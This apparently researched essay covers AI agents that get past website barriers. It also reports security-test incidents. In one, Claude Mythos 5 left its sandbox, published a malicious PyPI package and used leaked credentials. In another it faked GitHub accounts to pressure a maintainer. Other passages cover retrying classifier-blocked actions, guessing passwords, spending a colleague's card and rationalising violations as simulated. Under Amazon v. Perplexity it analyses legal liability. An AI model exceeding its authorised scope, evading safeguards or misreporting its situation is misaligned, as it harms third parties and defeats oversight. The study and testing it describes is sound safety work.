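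Retellings often left out this background. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) presented the exchange as what GPT-4 would do if it couldn't solve a CAPTCHA "but wanted to get into the website". A later blog post, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, pointed out that hiring a human was the only task the researchers had initially set. The researchers deliberately helped the model because they were looking for abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is a reasonable way to find out what a slightly better model might manage, but it is little evidence of what GPT-4 would have chosen to do.

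### The account Claude Mythos 5 opened

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to carry out an attack. It was not a web research product, and it ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models.

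The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a route open. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its thirtieth action. It then read in a document that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain Python package, and found that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software is installed. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the user to install it.

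To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. Email providers required a phone number, and a phone number cost money, so the model tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. None of this worked, but it eventually found an email service with fewer requirements and opened the PyPI account. It had settled on the plan before its 70th action and first published the package at around its 1,400th, out of 1,881 in the run.

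PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

CAPTCHAs caused much of the delay. PyPI's registration page had one, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), and the published transcript runs to 1,022 pages. The data scientist Colin Fraser, quoted in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026), estimated that attempts to solve CAPTCHAs took up "like 95% of the transcript". That figure, a casual remark on social media, is probably too high, since about a quarter of the model's actions came after it had published the first package. Fraser also noticed that Mythos 5 kept solving CAPTCHAs for half an hour after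 it had created an email address, so some of its persistence was apparently just a failure to detect that it had finished.

Mythos 5 decided, without being asked, to try to open an account, pass a CAPTCHA and find a phone number. The prompt did ask it to hack something and didn't specify which systems were in scope, so some aggressive behaviour was to be expected. Each subgoal was a step towards that task, and the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination with other agents or attempts to evade oversight.

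Anthropic was judging its own model, so its account calls for some caution. However, it published the full transcript and has given METR, the independent organisation that ARC Evals became, access to investigate. It also revised its earlier, more lenient account. In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package believing it was in a simulation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the model said it believed.

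### What happened when researchers edited the run

Mythos 5 could have realized from PyPI's bot protection that it had left the exercise. At action 81, the model wrote that this protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, but then concluded that the internet it was using was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time.

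Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to around 15% by action 250, when the model was still trying to register an email address, and was close to zero when it published the package. In one answer, Mythos 5 wrote that opening a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act, and that it would stop if it met identity checks that looked genuine. In the actual run, it tried to get a phone number when sites required one.

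A model's answers may not reflect what determines its actions, so Anthropic also used resampling. The researchers took the transcript up to a chosen point, changed something in it and had the model continue from there many times. If a piece of evidence was influencing the model's actions, changing it should change what the model did next.

The researchers chose one point where Mythos 5 was still exploring and another where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They made the computer output look more real or more simulated, for example by adding genuine or fake security certificates. At the second point, evidence of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations whichever evidence it was given, and in one case wrote that it was "proceeding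 regardless". Its remarks about simulation therefore didn't explain its behaviour well, because the researchers could largely reverse them without changing what it did.

Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that the system it was contacting was real. After the researchers added a line stating that the system was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

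In a separate experiment, researchers reminded the model just before a harmful action that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of continuations. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

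These percentages describe continuations of one unusual run. The model began each continuation with a history of having already left its test environment, which may have encouraged it to go on. In the longer continuations, another Claude model invented the websites' responses, and AI graders judged most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate, as Anthropic says.

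### The test in which a warning didn't work

A second incident casts doubt on how reliably clear evidence stops Mythos 5. It happened in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In the worst run, the model got past the sign-up checks on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. It submitted malicious code to a real project there and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

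This time the testers deliberately provided internet access, again with the safeguards off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. The instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise very difficult, if not impossible, to complete within the rules. The model looked for an outside route after its permitted attempts failed.

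*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 continued its attack even after being told its targets were real. AISI then rebuilt the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said doing so would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

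Anthropic's much narrower experiment tested one unambiguous line at one point in a single transcript. It shows that such a line can stop Mythos 5, but AISI's work suggests that it often won't.

### How often models push past a boundary

To find out whether other models would behave similarly, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one scenario, the model had a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, the model had everyday software, data and maintenance work that it couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

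| Model | Severely harmful action in the security task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in everyday work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The figures for the security task come from 150 runs. They don't show how likely a model is to do such things in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the task had no legitimate solution. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that the systems or people in it were fake, so a model that would behave well on the real internet could still have scored badly.

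The everyday tasks are closer to what a research agent faces when it can't open a page, since nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Sonnet 4.6 did worst on these tasks but did better than Mythos 5 on the security task, so how readily a model crosses a boundary seems to depend a good deal on the kind of work it is doing. The low rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggest that developers can reduce this behaviour.

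Anthropic also checked how its models respond to an explicit refusal. Its coding product has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews proposed actions, blocks dangerous ones and gives the model the reason. This classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When the researchers continued the run from such a block, Mythos 5 often tried a simple variation, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the four incidents, generally stopped the attack once blocked but kept gathering information. The researchers ran only a few of these continuations.

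In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and issued a command to abort. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented the command from working. The model tried unsuccessfully to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other systems and broke into a third party's machine.

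### Milder cases on ordinary websites

Anthropic says its earlier system cards describe milder forms of the same recklessness. For example, Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for user credentials. The most relevant evidence for web agents comes from the training of Mythos 5, which took place partly on imitation websites and applications. Flaws in some of these tasks made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes responded by guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords or bypassing logins and warnings. In one task, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card after noting that this might be financial misuse.

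Mythos 5 did this, and justified it on the grounds that the website wasn't real, in about 0.025% of its training episodes, or one in 4,000. The behaviour was concentrated in certain kinds of computer and website tasks, where the rate was about 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. For Mythos 5.1, the late rate was 0.022%. These figures also include fabricated data and other dishonest conduct, so the rate for bypassed logins alone must be lower. But Anthropic counted only episodes in which the model gave the simulation as its excuse, and would have missed any in which it got around a login without comment. The models had been given tasks that the simulated sites didn't let them finish properly. Such tasks may be rarer on real websites, but they may not be, since many sites now refuse AI agents.

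Anthropic also used a broader measure, which counted episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued for ignoring it and then violated it. That happened in about 2% to 3% of training episodes for most recent models, though it may be that few of these involved access to anything. The most common argument was that the tests wouldn't check whether the model had obeyed the constraint.

There is much less evidence from everyday use. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its internal transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four it had reported, but those transcripts came from testing, training and similar work, and a search for serious break-ins would not have found an agent passing a CAPTCHA. AISI said in August that there was no clear indication that activity like that seen in its tests was happening outside testing. The evidence for public products is mostly anecdotal,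 such as ChatGPT agent clicking Cloudflare's checkbox in July 2025. That agent may not have behaved consistently, as PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* mentions another user who replied that the agent had refused to do a CAPTCHA.

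## Is a workaround the model's own step towards an answer or a product decision?

The published transcript of the PyPI incident shows Claude Mythos 5 considering its options and choosing a plan. Most other reported cases left only a server log or a user's screenshots. This evidence fits three quite different explanations, and each could be wrong.

The model may have chosen the workaround, meaning that it received the refusal, could have stopped, and continued because that would help finish the task. This explanation is wrong if the model never received the refusal, if it didn't issue the action that got past the refusal, or if it would have acted the same way with nothing to gain.

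The developer may have built in the workaround, using code or settings that retried or disguised the request regardless of what the model wrote. This explanation is wrong if the workaround disappears when someone connects a different model to the same software.

A workaround may also be an unintended result of training. If the developer rewarded persistence, the model may have learned to keep going even when a site refuses access. This explanation is wrong if a version trained without that reward gets past refusals just as often.

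A model may pick a workaround because it helps with the current task, and also be inclined to pick it because of its training. Standing instructions are also a mixed case. If the developer's system prompt tells the model to try archived copies of blocked pages, the developer has made the decision even though the model carries it out.

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator can change one thing and keep the rest:

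| What changes | If the model chose it | If the developer built it in | If it follows from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt forbids going past a refusal | The workaround mostly stops | No change | It becomes rarer but may continue |
| A different model runs in the same software | The rate changes | The same requests arrive | The rate depends on how each model was trained |
| The fetching software loses its automatic retry | The model looks for another route | The workaround stops | The model looks for another route |
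| An open page also has the answer | The model uses the open page | No change | The model may keep trying the blocked page |

Training is the hardest cause to isolate, because a firm instruction may override a trained habit too. The cleanest test compares two versions of a model that differ only in what their training rewarded, and usually only the developer can run it.

### Changing the prompt, the model or the software

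*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested the effect of the prompt. Several agents had to log in to a server and report how full its disk was. The login worked, but the server displayed a notice refusing AI agents. Every agent stopped and reported the notice, though all of them completed the task when there was no notice. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt saying that the server's owner had authorised the check. The most capable model went ahead, but Anthropic's Claude Code gave the server's notice more weight and still stopped.

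The server and the task were the same, so the added line must have made the difference, as the choice explanation predicts. But the test was easy, because the notice was explicit and the task was trivial, whereas an agent that can't open a news article may get only an error code.

Two of Anthropic's security incidents show similar effects in harder conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website and mistaken it for part of its exercise. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model acted against the site in about 69% of continuations. Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on this rate. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A firmer note in the user's turn cut the rate to zero.

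In the other incident, an internal research model lost its target machine and searched for it on the internet. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the target disappearing. Some apparent persistence may therefore come from a prompt that offers no acceptable way to stop.

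The best comparison of models on ordinary web tasks is *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave thirteen models the same tools and asked each for information from a page it could not open. Some pages were on invented websites in a sandbox, and others were recordings of real sites. The researchers did not tell the models the access rules. They counted a violation if a model solved a CAPTCHA, extracted text hidden behind a paywall, opened a page that robots.txt disallowed or gave a false identity. Using a legitimate copy, such as an archived page, did not count.

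In the sandbox, violation rates ranged from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 28.7% for MiniMax-3.1-Flash. On the recorded sites, they ranged from 6.9% for Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next to 42.1%, again for MiniMax. The software was the same throughout, so it can't explain a fivefold difference between models. But it left compliance with robots.txt to the models, so some violations may have come from failing to check the file rather than deciding to ignore it. A fetcher that enforced the file would presumably have lowered every model's rate.

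Liu and colleagues also varied the prompt and the software for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Adding an explicit list of prohibited actions to the prompt reduced its sandbox violations from 11.0% to 8.3%, so about three-quarters remained despite the prohibition. Running the model inside Claude Code instead of a simple loop gave a rate of 11.4%, compared with 11.0%. The percentages are consistent with a count over all 675 sandbox runs, which would make the software difference about three runs.

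Software can still matter. Neither setup had an automatic disguised retry, so the test couldn't detect one. Ousat and colleagues also found that changing an agent's browser and account changed whether it passed reCAPTCHA v3, even though the model was just as willing to try.

Anthropic also had different models continue the PyPI transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of continuations, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The step therefore depended partly on the model, although single turns that follow another model's history don't show how the newer models would have handled the whole task.

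### How training can reward persistence

Developers often train research agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Because developers have to score a very large number of attempts, they use questions with short answers that a computer can check. *DeepDive* (2025) describes a typical system. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and each attempt is a series of searches and page visits that ends in an answer. The main reward is binary and depends on whether the answer is correct, while a smaller term encourages the model to vary its searches. Training compares each attempt with the others in its group.

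Suppose the best source for a question blocks the agent, and the model makes ten attempts at the question. In five, it stops and truthfully reports the block, which gets a reward of 0. In the other five, it uses a workaround. Two of these produce the correct answer and get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the two successes are 0.8 above average and the other eight attempts are 0.2 below it. The usual method also rescales these differences, but that doesn't change their signs. Training makes the successful workarounds more likely and everything else less likely, and it treats an honest stop the same as a wrong answer. Workarounds averaged 0.4 and stops averaged 0, so over many such questions the model would shift towards workarounds.

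To reverse this preference, the developer has to make the average workaround worth less than stopping. Let p be the chance that a workaround produces a correct answer, s the reward for stopping honestly, and d the share of workarounds that the developer's checker catches. A penalty for each caught workaround reverses the preference only if it is larger than (p − s) / d.

| Workarounds that succeed (p) | Reward for stopping (s) | Workarounds caught (d) | Penalty must exceed |
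|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 25% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 25% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0 | 25% | 3.2 |

When the checker catches only a quarter of workarounds, the penalty for a caught workaround has to be larger than the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding an honest stop with 0.3 brings the necessary penalty back down to 0.4. The last row suggests that a penalty large enough for one model may be too small for a more capable successor.

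Rewarding correct answers favours workarounds if the model meets refusals in training and sometimes gets past them. DeepDive's description of its reward doesn't show that this happened. *DeepResearcher* (2025) trained its agent on the live web and lists anti-crawling mechanisms among the technical challenges it overcame. If its engineers handled these in the surrounding software, the model may seldom have seen a refusal, and the engineers would have built any workaround used in training. *DeepResearcher* also reports that its trained agent stayed honest when it couldn't find an exact answer, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always train a model out of stopping and admitting that it hasn't found one.

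In another test, training apparently affected whether a model kept searching when it found no answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions, removed the passages that answered them from a search index, and had the search tool report that it had found no reliable results. Two general-purpose models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, answered "unknown" or something equivalent in at least 90% of cases. Search-R1, which its developers had trained to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the correct ones, did so in under 1% of cases. It searched more often instead, and in 72% of the wrong answers that followed, its reasoning described a finding that had not appeared in its search results.

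Based on the worked example, we would expect this from a model that was never rewarded for answering "unknown". But Search-R1 was built on an older Qwen model and used its own prompt, so its training isn't the only difference. The tool also reported that information was missing, not that a site had refused access, and searching again is acceptable in that case. The link between repeated searching and getting past a barrier is an inference.

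More refined reward schemes don't necessarily reward an agent for stopping either. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that when only the final answer is rewarded, search agents can take shortcuts and make up facts without penalty. It adds a reward for well-supported reasoning, but only when the answer is correct. An agent that stopped and truthfully reported that a site had refused it access would still get no reward.

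Developers also have reason to want agents that keep trying when a site blocks them. *SCOPE* (2025), which proposes a way to improve agents by revising their prompts, reports that its baseline agent adapted poorly to CAPTCHAs and "Access Denied" pages, often clicking the verify button or refreshing the page. In more than 180 instances, the agent used up its retries without trying an archived version or another domain, which *SCOPE* treats as a failure. An archived copy may be a legitimate source, but the example shows that a developer may want a workaround. If the developer then writes that preference into the prompt, the workaround is a product decision.

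### What the developers say about their training

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its long-running models spent an hour finding a way around a restriction on external access, where earlier, less persistent models had given up. This fits the training explanation, but the new model may also have been better at finding workarounds.

Anthropic's account is more informative because it includes a change in training. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic used a few early exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made an ordinary task impossible. The model earned reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle.

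Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. It had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the variation Anthropic was used to seeing. Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exercises, because the chosen version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and that penalty might have made the model more inclined to go ahead without permission.

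A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a broader set of such exercises. It then measured biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets the evidence or the rules in whatever way is convenient. The average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The experiment measured biased reasoning rather than workarounds, though the two often occurred together in the PyPI incident.

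Anthropic also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, that is, to get high scores by exploiting flaws in a task or its grading. In a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models did. Rewarding the wrong behaviour can produce serious boundary violations in other settings, at least when it is done on purpose.

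Other evidence counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily taught Mythos 5 to get around obstacles. Anthropic looked for a single root cause and didn't find one. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes, the model had invented an excuse to give up rather than persist. Training very probably affects how readily a model gets past refusals, but the evidence doesn't show that rewarding correct answers is the main reason Mythos 5 did so.

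### Applying the explanations to the reported cases

| Case | Most likely explanation | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's undeclared requests | Built in | Changing networks requires infrastructure that a model doesn't normally control | Inference |
| ChatGPT-User and robots.txt | Built in | OpenAI's documentation since December 2025, and a log showing the file and the forbidden page fetched within a second | Documented as policy; inferred for the earlier test |
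| The paywalled article with hidden text | Built in, after a user's request | The site sent the text, and the browsers probably read the page's structure | Inference |
| The rebuilt PCMag article | Avoiding the site built in or trained; substitute sources chosen by the model | Atlas avoided publishers suing OpenAI but still answered | Inference |
| The ticked checkbox | Chosen by the model | The agent's commentary called the click necessary | Inference from a stated reason |
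| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Chosen by the model, with training a likely contributor | The transcript, and experiments that changed the prompt or the model | Choice well supported; effect of training partly inferred |

The inference about Perplexity depends on how much control a model has over the requests that the developer's software sends, and this varies between tools. The fetch tool in *AgentHeal*, for example, let models write their own request headers, so a model could have given a false user agent string. But in the Perplexity case, Cloudflare also saw the requests move between IP addresses and networks, which requires somebody to rent the machines and connect them to the product.

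Disguise is also a common product feature. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents and notes that such agents commonly include stealth and anti-detection techniques, though these often made the agents easier to detect. Even if Perplexity's model decided when to use a disguised browser, the disguise was part of the product.

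When a paywalled article's text is hidden on screen but present in the page's code, the model may receive the text without encountering the paywall, and so may not make any decision about it. A tester could check this by giving the same model only screenshots. The product's way of reading pages was responsible for the workaround if the model now reports the paywall and stops, but the model was responsible if it looks for the text in the page's code.

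OpenAI probably arranged in advance for Atlas to avoid PCMag, but the model seems to have chosen the substitute sources itself, because they are an odd assortment for a programmed list. These are inferences that OpenAI could check against its records.

ChatGPT agent ticked one user's CAPTCHA checkbox but reportedly refused another user's CAPTCHA, which is weak evidence against a fixed rule to click. OpenAI's software may also have had different settings for the two users, or the tests may have looked different to the model.

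### Does "pursuing a goal" add anything?

A sceptic can object that these systems are all just programs. People don't usually say that a download manager has the goal of completing a download when it retries a broken connection, so it may seem pointless to say that a model got past a CAPTCHA in order to finish its task.

The objection is right about many news reports. If the only evidence is a screenshot of one click, saying that the model pursued its goal predicts nothing more than saying that it clicked. The model's own explanation helps only a little. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for treating its targets as simulated, and they warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor.

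Saying that a model is pursuing a task is useful when it helps predict what the model will do under changed conditions. A download manager retries whether or not the page says that access is prohibited, but Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site much less often after Anthropic added a sentence saying so. Nobody had programmed Mythos 5 to look for money when it needed a phone number. If it was pursuing the task, we would expect it to try other means when one fails and to drop those that no longer help. These predictions can be wrong, and they don't depend on the model wanting or feeling anything.

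There is no sharp line between a model's own step and a product decision. A programmer could write a fetcher with hundreds of rules for different refusals, and it would look flexible too. The practical difference is that people could find out in advance what the fetcher would do by reading its rules, while they have to run a model to see what it does.

### Do developers answer for all of it anyway?

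Another objection is that the distinction is false because a developer chooses the training, the tools and the prompt. On this view, if the model's choice came from the company's training, it was a product decision.

A developer can be responsible under all three explanations. In Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, for example, the model chose the attack, but the company had decided to leave out exercises that might have made it less likely. A court may also treat an agent as the tool of whoever runs it, however the workaround came about.

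But knowing who is responsible for a workaround doesn't tell you what caused it, and anyone who wants to prevent another one needs to know the cause. If Perplexity's fetcher had a rule to retry through another browser, an engineer could quickly delete the rule, and retraining the model wouldn't help. If the model chose the browser itself, the developer would have to remove its access to that browser, change its instructions or change its training. A company that misidentifies the cause could announce a fix in good faith and find that the workarounds continue.

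The cause also affects how much the developer knew. Somebody had to write the code for a disguised retry, but a habit that emerges from training may surprise the people who trained the model. Surprise is becoming a weaker excuse now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published cases of persistent models getting past restrictions. A developer that sees this in its own tests and releases the model unchanged has decided to accept the workarounds, even if nobody originally intended them.

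### An experiment for a disputed case

If a company says the model acted on its own when its research agent obtained an article from a site that had blocked it, an investigator with access to the system could test that claim. The investigator could set up secret test sites, as Cloudflare did, each with a unique reference number and a block on the agent's declared fetcher. The investigator would then ask the agent for the numbers while separately recording every instruction the model gives to its tools and every request that reaches the sites.

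Comparing the model's requests with those the site received might be enough to answer the question. If the model requested the page once but the site received a declared request followed by a disguised one, the software sent the second request without an instruction from the model. If the model received the refusal and then opened the address in another browser, the model initiated the second attempt, though the company had supplied the browser.

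If the records were ambiguous, the investigator could test every combination of two models, two prompts and two fetchers. One prompt would be the product's normal one, and the other would add an instruction to stop at refusals. One fetcher would be the product's own, and the other would make a single request and clearly explain any refusal. A workaround built into the product would appear with both models and both prompts, but only with the product's fetcher. A workaround the model chose would vary with the model and the prompt, and the model would try other routes when given the single-request fetcher. Some of the sites should have no barrier, to confirm that the agent can do the task at all. For others, an open page should carry the same number as the blocked one, to see whether the agent still tries the blocked page when it has nothing to gain.

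A developer could test the effect of training by taking one partly trained model and continuing its training in two separate runs, only one of which rewards stopping at a refusal. Everything else would have to stay the same, including any penalty for asking questions. Anthropic's later experiment with Mythos 5 came close to this, but it measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, not how often the model got past a website's refusal.

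Fifty runs in each condition would usually be enough to identify a built-in retry that happens every time, but an investigator would need roughly 1,900 independent runs in each to reliably detect a change as small as the one from 11.0% to 8.3% in *AgentHeal*. Outsiders can do much of this testing with their own fetchers and models available through an API. With a finished product such as Perplexity's, they can see only the requests that reach their sites, so the company would have to run the experiment itself or give outsiders access.

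## Who is legally responsible when an agent gets past a barrier?

In the United States, the answer so far depends on which law the site owner sues under. A federal appeals court has held that, under the main anti-hacking statute, the person using a browser agent accesses the website, not the company that made the agent. A trial court has let a claim against an AI company proceed under a copyright rule on bypassing access controls. Neither court had to decide whether a model chose the workaround, and neither has held anyone liable.

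### Amazon's suit over Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, over the Assistant, an optional agent in the Comet browser that could shop in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. According to a summary of the complaint by HaystackID, a legal-data company, Amazon said it had raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31. Amazon also complained that Comet used Chrome's user agent string and did not identify its agent. Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

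Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law that carries criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond the access it had, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. She had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke another company's access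 even when users have agreed to it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

Chesney's order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which would then be the one entering Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

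### Why the user "accessed" Amazon

The three judges unanimously vacated the injunction on August 4. Their reasoning depends on how Comet works. If a user asks the Assistant to find a cheap kettle on Amazon, the browser on the user's laptop requests a page, and Amazon's server sends it to the laptop. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, such as to click the second result. The laptop then sends the next request to Amazon.

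Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges found the clearest account of this arrangement in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group EFF filed with Mozilla and three other organisations.

They first found that Perplexity's own computers do not communicate with Amazon's. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. On that reading, Perplexity's computers do not do enough to count as accessing Amazon's when they receive screenshots and send back instructions.

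The judges then considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's systems. Amazon argued that it was, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant's actions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a shopper's address at checkout. The judges held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and did not choose between the two companies' descriptions.

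That left the possibility that the Assistant itself accessed them. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which federal law defines to include individuals, companies and other associations. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

This last point would not have cleared Perplexity by itself, since people who break into computers normally use tools. The important question is who was using the tool, and the location of the computers doesn't fully answer it. A criminal can use malware on someone else's laptop to enter a bank's systems without ever contacting the bank directly. Comet's users, by contrast, wanted the visits to Amazon. The decision is therefore easiest to defend when an agent does roughly what its user asked, and harder when it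 does something the user neither requested nor expected.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. They worried that a ruling for Amazon could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. The judges accepted that California defines access more broadly, but still asked which person had accessed the computer or caused the access. This part of the decision is perhaps less convincing, because Perplexity's servers send the instructions that lead to each click and so arguably help to cause the access.

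On the other requirements for an injunction, HaystackID reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm abstract. Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company alleged. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

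### What the decision left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Their decision covers only access under the two computer-crime laws, based on the evidence they had at the time. They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether it could be liable under other laws. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), they also expressly left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. They did not settle the dispute over Comet's Chrome label either, so they did not approve of disguising an agent.

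Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. It argued that the decision weakened owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex (2026). It also said the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court rejected the request on September 10. The case continues before Chesney.

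EFF thinks the decision is right legally and technically, because users operate the tool and Perplexity does not. Its lawyer Andrew Crocker said the decision prevents the CFAA from turning browser makers into hackers, according to HaystackID. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the American Civil Liberties Union had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The institute sees the decision as a refusal to apply computer-crime law to tools that automate people's access to their own information.

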